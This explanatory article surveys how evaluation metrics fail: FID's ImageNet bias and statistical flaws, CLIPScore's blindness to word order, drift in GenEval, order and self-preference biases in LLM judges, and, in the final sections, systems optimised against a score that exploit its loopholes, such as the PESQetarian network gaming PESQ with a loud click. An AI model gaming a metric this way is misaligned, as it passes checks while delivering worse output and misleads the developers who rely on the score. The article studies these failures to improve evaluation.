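ImageNet has categories for seat belts and bow ties but none for people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects FID for generated portraits. They calculated FID for 49,999 generated images plus one more, and measured how strongly each region of the extra image affected the result. The most influential regions were usually outside the face, where Inception had detected an object such as a seat belt or a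 graduation cap. For pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet categories, the influential regions matched the cat much better.

This suggested a way to lower FID without improving any image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 images with an existing generator, StyleGAN2. They set each image's probability of being drawn so that the selection's features would match those of the real photographs, then drew 50,000. To check whether the selection was really better, they also measured the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

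| Images | FID, random selection | FID, matched selection | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

These images did not look obviously better, although a new generator that reduced FID by 60% would count as a breakthrough and its images should show a clear improvement. Both the images that the procedure favoured most and those it favoured least included realistic and visibly faulty pictures in about equal proportions.

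Developers can exploit this weakness by accident. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Some developers speed up training by building the second network from one already trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained such a system, Projected FastGAN, until its FID on faces was about the same as StyleGAN2's. Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted, and its Fréchet distance was clearly worse when computed with CLIP features. The pretrained network probably trained the generator to reproduce details that matter for ImageNet categories, which also affect FID.

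### The assumption of normality

Inception's features for real photographs don't follow a normal distribution. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues applied three standard tests to the features of 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected normality with near certainty. This is unsurprising, because a network trained to separate 1,000 categories should produce clustered features, while a normal distribution has a single peak.

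In a two-dimensional example, they moved four overlapping clusters apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The distance from the starting distribution, calculated with FID's formula, stayed at zero throughout.

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for any distribution that has some variation, there is a different distribution at an FID of zero from it. If the real features are not normally distributed, the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is at zero. If they are normally distributed, so is one that takes only the values −1 and +1, suitably scaled, in each independent direction, as in the example above.

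Chen then did this with actual pixels. A program started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their features came close to those of a set of real photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scored 58.6. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a popular alternative, doesn't assume normality, but it uses the same features and compares only their simpler statistics. It was close to zero for both sets and slightly lower for the noise.

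Such images are unlikely to arise by accident, and the program had matched them to the same photographs that Chen used for scoring. The assumption of normality seems to do much less harm with ordinary generators. Stein and colleagues scored 41 ordinary generators with FID's formula and with KID's, and the rankings were essentially the same whenever both formulas used the same features. A developer comparing such generators should therefore worry about the feature network before the distance formula.

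### Estimates from a limited number of images

In Chen's test, real photographs scored 58.6 against other real photographs, although the true distance is zero. With only 512 images per set, the estimated means and covariances differ by chance. FID squares such differences, so they add up instead of cancelling out. In another collection, the FID between two sets of real images fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images per set to 1.99 with 25,000.

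Using the same number of images for every generator doesn't fully solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the average estimate from N images is approximately:

estimated FID = true FID + K / N

K depends on the generator. With one feature, and real images with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, K is about s² + s/2, where s is the generator's own standard deviation. Generator A has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and generator B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.88:

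| | True distance | Average estimate, 50 images | Average estimate, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Generator B | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.016 |

A is better, but B gets the better score with 50 images because B's images vary less, which makes its estimates less noisy. The same thing can happen with real features. When Chen made a set of 2,500 real images less varied by moving their features 10% closer to the average, FID fell slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. In a harder test with 200 images per set, FID correctly distinguished a mild loss of variety from a severe one only 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

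Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two separately trained GANs with the same design. One had the better FID with few images, and the other had the better FID with many. They correct for this by calculating FID for several numbers of images, N, plotting the results against 1/N, and extending the straight line to 1/N = 0, which represents an unlimited number of images.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images to get a reliable FID for the generator Stable Diffusion. Stein and colleagues found that the extrapolated score still fell somewhat as they added images. They recommend the ordinary formula with 50,000 images, because a bias that is similar for all generators doesn't change their ranking. That is reasonable for large gaps, but not very reassuring when two generators differ by a few tenths of a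 point.

### When raters prefer the image set with the worse FID

Jayasumana and colleagues checked FID against human judgments of images from two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model. One version ran all its steps, and the other stopped early, which made its images worse. Three people compared the two images for each of 1,633 prompts.

| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by most raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
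| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID, extrapolated | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

This comparison helps locate the fault. The order remained wrong even though the researchers had resized the images carefully, extrapolation removes most of the sample-size bias, and KID doesn't assume normality. These scores mainly have Inception's features in common. CMMD, the researchers' own metric, uses CLIP features and a different distance formula, and it agreed with the raters.

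The test is weakened by a mismatch, because the raters judged images made from one set of prompts and the automated scores came from images made from another. A second experiment avoids this problem. Muse builds each image from a grid of codes, and the researchers replaced about a fifth of the codes at random. The images became visibly worse, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

### 207,000 judgments of real and generated images

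Stein and colleagues ran a much larger test with 41 generators and four collections of images. They produced 100,000 images with each generator and recruited 1,036 people online, at least 25 per generator. Each person saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or fake. Participants practiced on 40 images and then judged 200 test images, half of them real, learning the correct answer after each choice. The researchers collected more than 207,000 responses and ranked the generators by people's error rate, which would be 50% if they were guessing.

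The generators included GANs and diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. On three of the four collections, people found the diffusion models' images significantly more realistic than every other type's. On the fourth, photographs of faces, diffusion models and GANs did not differ significantly. FID often ranked the GANs higher, and it did not correlate strongly with the human error rate outside CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures. For example, StyleGAN-XL had the lowest human error rate of the 11 ImageNet generators (15%), while the best diffusion model reached 33%.

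Before blaming FID, Stein and colleagues tested other explanations for the mismatch:

- **Variety:** FID also depends on how varied the images are, so diffusion models might have scored badly for producing repetitive ones. The researchers estimated the number of effectively different images within each ImageNet category. A GAN called GigaGAN was further from the variety of real photographs than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID.
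- **Rare images:** People might mistake unusual images for fake ones, which would penalise varied generators. The researchers therefore compared how rare each real photograph was with how many people called it fake. They found no relationship for ImageNet or faces. A weak one for bedrooms disappeared after they removed the 6% of "real" images that people most often called fake, some of which were in fact computer renderings.
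- **Copying:** A generator could look realistic by reproducing its training images. Many did this on CIFAR10, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence of exact copies on the three larger collections.

In the second check, rarity still had a correlation of 0.22 with "fake" responses on CIFAR10 when the researchers measured rarity with Inception features. This hardly affects the conclusion, since CIFAR10 is the one dataset where FID and people largely agreed.

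### Replacing the feature network

Stein and colleagues then kept FID's formula and replaced Inception with eight other networks in turn. They recommend DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without category labels. Their published results give these Spearman correlations between the DINOv2 distance and the human error rate, ignoring the minus sign:

| Images | Generators | Highest human error rate | Correlation |
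|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 13 | 44% | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 33% | 0.84 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | 39% | 0.98 |
| Faces | 9 | 30% | 0.38 |

Changing the network fixed most of the disagreement, while changing the distance formula had barely altered the ranking. This is good evidence that the network was the main problem.

The repair is less convincing for faces. With only nine generators, a correlation of 0.38 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose DINOv2 after comparing all nine networks on the same human ratings, so its advantage over the runners-up needs to be confirmed on new ratings. Those ratings should cover newer generators, since all 41 date from 2023 or earlier.

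### Realism is only half of what FID measures

One objection is that FID shouldn't agree perfectly with these raters. A generator that produced the same flawless photograph every time would fool everyone who saw only one of its images, but it would still be a bad generator, and its poor FID would be correct.

Two versions of a diffusion model called DiT show this in a less extreme form. Strong "guidance" is a setting that makes each image more typical of its category:

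| | Human error rate | Effectively different images per category | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, weak guidance | 29% | 14.2 | 79 |
| DiT, strong guidance | 33% | 5.6 | 99 |
| Real photographs | | 15.9 | |

People found the strongly guided images more realistic, but the weakly guided ones had a better Fréchet distance because they were much more varied. Anyone who chose a metric only for its agreement with the error rate would count this mismatch against DINOv2, although sensitivity to variety is a strength.

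Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it didn't explain the disagreement, so the objection doesn't vindicate FID. But it does show that realism and variety need separate tests. Developers can check realism against human ratings, and check variety using image sets with a known loss of it. FID passed one such variety test, rising from 6.0 to 57.9 as Chen made a face generator's output steadily less varied, using 5,000 images per set.

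A single distance also cannot show what is wrong with the images. As Chen increased DiT's guidance, FID was lowest at a moderate setting and rose on either side, where the images were too scattered or too alike. Chen's own metric, ZID, adds a sign that distinguishes the two cases, which could help a developer decide whether to raise or lower the guidance. Chen did not test ZID against human ratings.

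### Where FID remains useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run and for detecting failed training. They also find that when a small change to a system improves its FID, the images usually improve too. FID is most likely to mislead when the two generators being compared differ in design or training, since one may happen to reproduce ImageNet details more closely.

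A recent study of faces supports this. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) saved 24 versions of one GAN during training, with FIDs from 4.7 to 20.8. Twenty people each saw 720 generated faces and 720 photographs, each for about a third of a second, and labelled them real or fake. They labelled generated faces real more often when the faces came from versions with a lower FID. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%.

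Individual faces often did not fit the pattern. Some from the best versions looked fake because of badly drawn glasses or unnatural skin, and some from worse versions looked real. Nierula and colleagues call these systematic blind spots of FID. They may be right about glasses, given what Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found about objects outside the face. But FID describes a whole set, so some images will always be better or worse than the set's score suggests. Nierula and colleagues also identified the faults by looking at selected examples, without counting how often each occurred.

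The choice of network matters just as much for sound. The Fréchet Audio Distance applies FID's formula to features of audio clips, and its original version takes them from VGGish, a network that Google trained on the sound of YouTube videos. VGGish receives mono audio at 16,000 samples a second, which cannot contain frequencies above 8,000 hertz. A music generator could therefore ruin the cymbals' highest frequencies or lose the stereo effect without changing its score. Researchers have tried other networks, including some trained on music, but each one makes the Fréchet Audio Distance a different metric. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same network and the same reference recordings.

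### The parts of an LLM judge

An LLM judge also has parts that can fail separately: the model, the prompt, the rubric, and the parser, which turns the model's written answer into a score or label.

The model corresponds to FID's feature network, because a flaw that either one cannot detect won't affect its score. With the same prompt, Norman and colleagues' judges ranged from poor to almost perfect on JudgeBench, depending on the model. A company that offers a model online may update it without changing its name, so users should record the exact version, as they should for PESQ.

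Changes to the prompt have less predictable effects. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, worked examples helped more reliably than step-by-step reasoning, so a more elaborate prompt does not necessarily make a better judge.

The rubric determines what the judge should measure, much as FID's formula determines which differences between two sets of images affect the score. If the rubric doesn't define fluency, as in one of the papers that reused SummEval, a better judge model may just apply its own definition more consistently.

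The parser is the easiest part to overlook, as resizing was for FID. If a judge writes its scores in the form "Score: 4/5" and the parser records the last number, every answer gets a 5, whatever score the judge gave. Less obvious choices matter too, such as how to count "cannot assess".

To find the weak part, a developer can do what Stein and colleagues did with FID: change one component, keep the rest fixed, and compare every version with the same human labels. But components can also interact. Suppose people have labelled 200 transcripts and found violations in 40. The old judge model answers "violation" or "safe", and the parser flags any answer that contains the word "violation". A newer model answers "violation" or "no violation". These are the rates of agreement with people:

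| | Parser looks for the word "violation" | Parser reads the whole label |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 90% |
| New model | 20% | 95% |

The old parser counts every answer from the new model as a violation, so the judge is right only about the 40 real violations. A developer who upgraded only the model would conclude that it was far worse, and changing only the parser would show no benefit. They would have to change both to see that the new model is better.

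The number of combinations grows quickly, since three options for each of the four parts already give 81 judges to test. To run fewer tests, the developer should change one part at a time and read a few dozen raw answers whenever the agreement rate moves sharply. In this example, the developer would find the fault by reading the first few "no violation" answers marked as violations. After choosing a combination, the developer should measure its accuracy on new labelled transcripts.

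## Checking what a score responds to: CLIPScore and its successors

FID compares images only with other images, so it cannot show whether a generator followed its instructions. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generator that draws a cat when asked for a dog and a dog when asked for a cat, but could still have an almost perfect FID. Developers therefore often report a second score, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text.

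### How CLIPScore works

CLIP is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training made the embeddings of matching images and captions point in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric:

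CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0)

Here v is the image's embedding, c is the caption's, and cos(v, c) is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative value, and most values lay between 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75, which doesn't mean the caption is 75% correct. The multiplication doesn't change which of two captions scores higher.

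They designed the metric to grade captions that programs write for existing images. Older metrics compared each caption with several that people had written for the same image, while CLIPScore needs only the image. These are its correlations with human ratings, measured with Kendall's tau (roughly, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders):

| Collection | Human ratings | CLIPScore | Best earlier metric |
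|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | 17,000, on a scale from 1 to 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Flickr8K-CF | 145,000, yes or no | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Composite | 12,000, on a rating scale | 0.54 | 0.52 |

CLIP might have seen some of these images in training, so the researchers also used 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore chose the caption that most raters preferred, compared with 72% for always choosing the shorter caption. It agreed with people only 65% of the time on news photographs, while a metric that used a reference caption reached 93%. News captions often include facts that the picture doesn't show, such as who organised a house tour.

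Researchers later adopted CLIPScore for grading image generators, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes. This is a different task, because the metric compares images for a fixed text. Koo and colleagues tested it on a collection in which people had ranked real photographs and images from nine generators for the same prompts. CLIPScore gave its best score to the generator that people liked least and its worst score to the photographs, which people had ranked second. It put only 7 of the 45 possible pairs of sources in the same order as people did.

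Their table also gives CLIPScore a squared correlation of 0.63 with the human ranking, which looks respectable. But squaring removes the minus sign, and their figures imply a correlation of about −0.80. The human ranking has some oddities of its own, such as placing Stable Diffusion 2.0 far below older generators, so such a complete reversal may be unusual. In a test of nine newer generators, though, the one that people liked most again had the lowest CLIPScore. (The votes in that test came from different prompts.)

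### Minimal pairs

"An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words but describe different pictures. If a score depends only on which objects appear, it will be the same for both captions. A minimal-pair test checks for this by changing only one property and seeing whether the score responds correctly.

Suppose a metric gives these scores to a picture of each scene:

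| | Picture: astronaut on horse | Picture: horse on astronaut |
|---|---|---|
| "An astronaut riding a horse" | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "A horse riding an astronaut" | 0.78 | 0.72 |

For each picture, the right caption scores higher. But for the second caption, the wrong picture scores higher (0.78 against 0.72), because the metric gives the familiar scene a higher score whatever the text. This metric could be used to check captions, but it would reward a generator for ignoring an unusual prompt.

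*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents 400 such sets of two captions and two images. A model passes the text test if it chooses the right caption for both images, the image test if it chooses the right image for both captions, and the group test if it passes both.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

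CLIP did worse than random guessing on the image test, which is the test most similar to ranking generators. This can happen if a model gives the same image the higher score for both captions, as in the example.

Some of the sets test more than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the sets require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. CLIP failed the group test on 92% of the sets, so these two categories, which together make up less than a third, can't account for most of its failures.

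*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test, ARO, with more than 50,000 items. For example, given a photograph of a horse eating grass, a model had to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right about 63% of the time on such relations and 62% of the time on which object had which attribute. Guessing would give 50%.

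CLIP had done well on earlier tests, most of which required models to match photographs with captions in a large collection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of those captions and found that most models did almost as well as before. If only one photograph in the collection shows a horse on grass, a model can find it from the two nouns alone. CLIPScore had also passed a minimal-pair test in its original paper, but that test changed only nouns. CLIPScore chose the right caption 87% of the time when the wrong one had a single noun replaced, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle".

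Minimal pairs can also be faulty, because people can reject some wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", without looking at the picture. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports that a captioning model with no image input got almost 99% on ARO's word-order tests. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found that programs that checked only grammar or plausibility beat 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten such tasks. So a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that a model relates the words to the image.

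Hsieh and colleagues built their own test by having ChatGPT write plausible, fluent captions with one change. People checked that each caption was wrong for its image, and the researchers then removed items until the text-only programs had no advantage. Retraining CLIP on swapped captions had raised its ARO score on relations from 63% to 81%, but this kind of training helped much less on the new test. Text-only programs have no advantage on Winoground either, because each caption is right for one of the two images. A model without access to the images would choose the same caption both times and fail every text test.

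### Asking questions about an image

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced the comparison of embeddings with questions. For the prompt "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions with expected answers, such as "Is the dog wet?" and "What animal is in the picture?"
2. Another model answers them from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two disagree.
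3. A model that can answer questions about images answers the rest from the generated picture.
4. The score is the share of answers that match.

TIFA's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. A developer can also read the wrong answers to learn what is missing from the image. But averaging the answers can hide the most important mistake. For the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut", the questions might be whether there is a horse, whether there is an astronaut, and whether the horse is riding. A picture of an astronaut riding a horse would score two out of three, even though it reverses who is riding.

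VQAScore uses one question, "Does this image show [the prompt]?", and takes the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) compares it with CLIPScore:

| Test | CLIPScore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group test | 7.8% | 46.0% |
| DrawBench, AUC for telling matching images from others (guessing: 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| TIFA160, pairs in the same order as people's ratings | 54% | 71% |

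This is a large improvement, although 46% is still far below the 85.5% that people reached on Winoground.

### Scores trained on human preferences

Other developers trained scoring models directly on people's choices between images. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 comparisons. PickScore used choices collected through a web application, which produced a dataset of about 500,000 images. For HPSv2, people ranked images from four diffusion models. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP, retrained to give the preferred image a higher similarity to the prompt.

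Koo and colleagues compared several scores, including their own cFreD, a Fréchet distance that also takes the prompts into account:

| Score | Pairs in the right order (of 45) | Squared correlation, four other generators |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 7 | 0.12 |
| ImageReward | 38 | 0.81 |
| FID | 39 | 0.70 |
| HPSv2 | 40 | 0.83 |
| cFreD | 41 | 0.73 |

The top four scores are within three pairs of each other in the first column, so the test cannot show which is best. HPSv2 also had an advantage because its training data included images from four of the generators in the test and ratings from the same annotators.

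FID put 39 pairs in the right order without using the prompts, so the human ranking probably depended mainly on how good the images looked. A score could do well here without checking the relations a prompt describes, such as who is riding whom. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) found that PickScore did no better than chance on Winoground-style tests, perhaps for a similar reason. When people choose between two images for an ordinary prompt, their choice rarely depends on word order, so a model trained on those choices has little opportunity to learn it.

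The prompts and the form of the human ratings may change which score performs best. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (2025) that nobody had measured these effects systematically.

### Multimodal judges

In many recent benchmarks, the judge is a language model that accepts images. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) used such judges to look for specific failures, such as the wrong number of objects or the wrong colours. *DynEval* (2026) grades both image quality and how well the image matches the prompt, and targets failures that earlier evaluators often missed or scored inconsistently.

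*GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on 510 tasks with newly invented rules, such as a world where an object's colour determines its weight. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave separate grades for following the rule, preserving objects that should stay the same, and appearance. People wrote a hint for each task describing what a correct image must contain, and the researchers averaged the grades over three runs. On tasks that contradicted common sense, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro scored 91 out of 100 for appearance but 53 for following the rule, a weakness that a single combined grade would have hidden.

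Nano Banana Pro also ranked first overall, and Google makes both that model and the judge. The hints leave the judge less room to favour a related model, but they don't rule out such favouritism. One inexpensive check is to add a judge from another developer. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does this for another image benchmark, asking models from two developers the same questions about each image. People should look at the images if only one judge finds an improvement, though two judges that agree could still be making the same mistake.

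### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

Even a score that once agreed with human judgments can become misleading. *GenEval*, a popular benchmark from 2023, has 553 simple prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. An object-detection program finds the objects in each image, fixed rules check their positions, and CLIP identifies their colours. When the benchmark appeared, its verdicts agreed with human judgments on 83% of images.

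Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked it again with 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators. Three people looked at each image. These are the shares of images judged correct for seven of the generators:

| Generator | People | GenEval | Expected with constant error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54% |
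| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 65% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 78% |

GenEval's error grew from about 2 points to 17.7, in a field where papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points as progress. It also scored Gemini 3.4 points below Bagel, while people rated Gemini 5.4 points higher, a gap too large to be chance.

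Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the images. GenEval's object detector was trained on older photographs and can fail on newer generators' output. GenEval's rules can also fail. If an image correctly shows a suitcase under a table, GenEval is likely to reject it because the rectangles around the two objects overlap.

But much of the growing error would have appeared even if GenEval had stayed equally accurate. The last column of the table shows what to expect if GenEval always rejects 17% of correct images and accepts 17% of incorrect ones, which fits the original 83% agreement. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Gemini produces few incorrect images, so wrong rejections far outnumber wrong acceptances, and the expected score is about 15 points too low. Constant error rates would have kept Gemini above Bagel, however,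 so GenEval's error rates must have differed between generators to produce the false ranking.

The researchers found better evidence of declining accuracy in VQAScore. They ran it with three question-answering models, released between August 2024 and September 2025, and measured the AUC for each generator's images. Unlike the total score, AUC doesn't depend on how many images are correct. Each model did well on images from generators older than itself and worse on images from newer ones.

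Their replacement, Soft-TIFA, uses a question about each element of the prompt and records the probability of the right answer. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which falls sharply if any element is wrong. For the astronaut on the horse, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.67, but the geometric mean is 0.45.

On new and harder prompts, Soft-TIFA's AUC against human verdicts was 0.945, compared with 0.924 for VQAScore and 0.916 for TIFA. It also declined less on newer generators, although Kamath and colleagues warn that it may still drift over a longer period. Soft-TIFA's scores are not success rates, since Gemini scored 44.6 out of 100 but people found every element correct in only 31% of its images.

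### Order, length, style and self-preference in LLM judges

Minimal pairs can also show whether an LLM judge responds to things it should ignore:

| Property | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap the two answers | The same answer wins |
| Length | Pad one answer with repetition | The padded answer gains nothing |
| Style | Change the layout or wording, but not the content | The verdict stays the same |
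| Self-preference | Replace a rival's answer with an equally good one from the judge's own model | The win rate stays the same |

**Order** is the easiest to test. Norman and colleagues found the largest bias towards one position in Qwen 3 8B (19 points, as described earlier) and the smallest in Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.2 points). GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points despite being recent. Order also tended to matter more on the harder benchmark. The median judge changed its verdict after a swap in 9% of cases on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

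As noted earlier, the difference in length between answers was almost uncorrelated with these judges' verdicts, with a correlation of at most 0.01. But the longer answers also differed in content, so this was not a minimal-pair test. A judge that rewarded padding in some answers and penalised useful detail in others could also have a correlation near zero. Adding padding to otherwise identical answers would be a more direct test.

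Style changed about 5.5% of the verdicts on scientific claims described in the first section. The effect is small, but it could matter if one chatbot's answers always have the more favourable layout.

Self-preference is the hardest bias to isolate, because two models never write identical answers. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and that Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25 points higher. Both judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish self-preference.

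Comparing a model's judgments with those of unrelated judges helps isolate self-preference. Suppose people choose a model's answers over a rival's 50% of the time, the model itself chooses them 60% of the time, and several unrelated judges choose them 58% of the time. Most of the 10-point excess then comes from something all the judges favor, perhaps the model's style, and at most about 2 points come from self-preference.

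### How a biased judge can have high agreement

A metric can have these faults and still show high average agreement because most test items don't depend on them. CLIP did well at matching captions for the same reason.

Suppose one answer is clearly better in 80% of a benchmark's pairs, and the two answers are close in quality in the other 20%. A judge is right on 95% of the clear pairs but always chooses the first answer in the close ones. If the answers are in random order, it is right on half of the close pairs, so it agrees with people on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of all pairs.

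A developer then uses this judge to compare a new chatbot with the previous version. The two are equally good, and 80% of the pairs are close. The developer's program always puts the new version's answer first, so the new version wins all the close pairs and half of the clear ones, for a win rate of 90% instead of the true 50%. Running each pair in both orders would expose the fault, because the winner would change in every close pair.

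## Testing a score that systems are optimised against

Most of the earlier tests used outputs that nobody had chosen for their scores. But developers often generate many outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, or train a system to raise the score. A metric that agrees well with people on ordinary outputs can be badly wrong about outputs obtained in these ways.

### How selection finds a metric's errors

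Take the earlier example of a metric with a correlation of 0.89, where true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the metric's random error 0.5. If both follow normal distributions, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs will have a score about 3.6 above average, but its quality will be only about 2.9 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, with score and quality measured from their averages:

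expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The score exaggerates the improvement, but selecting more strongly for a high score still gives better outputs.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a fault that gives it a score of 6, although its quality is −2. A validation test with 200 random outputs will probably contain no such output, and even in a huge test the correlation would fall only from 0.89 to 0.87. But the faulty output wins whenever it is among the candidates:

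| Candidates to choose from | Chance that the winner is faulty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Training can make this worse, because a system can learn to produce the fault every time. It can also learn to produce outputs unlike any in the validation test.

### The PESQetarian

In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira and colleagues trained the same neural network to remove noise from speech in three ways. They trained the first version to minimise the MSE between its output and the clean recording. They trained the second, which they called the PESQetarian, only to raise PESQ. A network cannot learn from PESQ directly, because the program doesn't calculate how changes to the audio would affect the score, so they used a close approximation called torch-pesq. They trained the third version to raise PESQ while distorting the waveform, to expose loopholes in the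 metric.

| | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | Intelligibility (ESTOI) | Speech recogniser's word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed noisy speech | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Trained on MSE | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 0.84 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art on this benchmark. Ten audio experts then listened to ten recordings, each as clean speech, as noisy speech and as processed by the three networks, and rated the versions from 0 to 100. They rated the PESQetarian's output lowest, below the unprocessed noisy speech, probably because the network added high-pitched artefacts. They gave the network trained on MSE the highest rating of the three.

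The problem was visible in both the POLQA and DNSMOS scores. A developer who checked only intelligibility and word errors would have missed it, because the intelligibility score rose and the word errors barely changed.

The third network had learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. To find out how much the click mattered, de Oliveira and colleagues replaced the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666, without using the network or removing any noise. The average PESQ rose to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

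The main cause was PESQ's level alignment, which estimates a recording's power by adding up its squared samples. Suppose a four-second recording has 64,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05. Their squares add up to 160, and the click adds 666², or 443,556. PESQ therefore estimates the power at almost 2,800 times its real value, adjusts the level wrongly, and greatly underestimates the disturbance. PESQ misses the click because it fades each frame in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by 0.

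De Oliveira and colleagues repaired torch-pesq by basing the power estimate on the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which one extreme value hardly affects. After the repair, the click had almost no effect, and torch-pesq's scores still had a correlation of 0.973 with those of ordinary PESQ. But the PESQetarian relied on a different loophole, which this repair did not close.

De Oliveira and colleagues also showed that exploiting PESQ doesn't require a trained network. For six noisy recordings, a program adjusted the samples over 25,000 steps to raise the torch-pesq score, leaving the first and last few hundred fixed to rule out the click. The program could have reached a perfect score by reproducing the clean speech, but the researchers heard distortion and amplified noise in the results. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. In their published examples,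 PESQ for the noisiest of the six recordings rose from 1.10 to 3.27. For some recordings, ordinary PESQ eventually began to fall while torch-pesq kept improving, so the program seems to have exploited small differences between the two versions of the metric.

### PESQ as one goal among several

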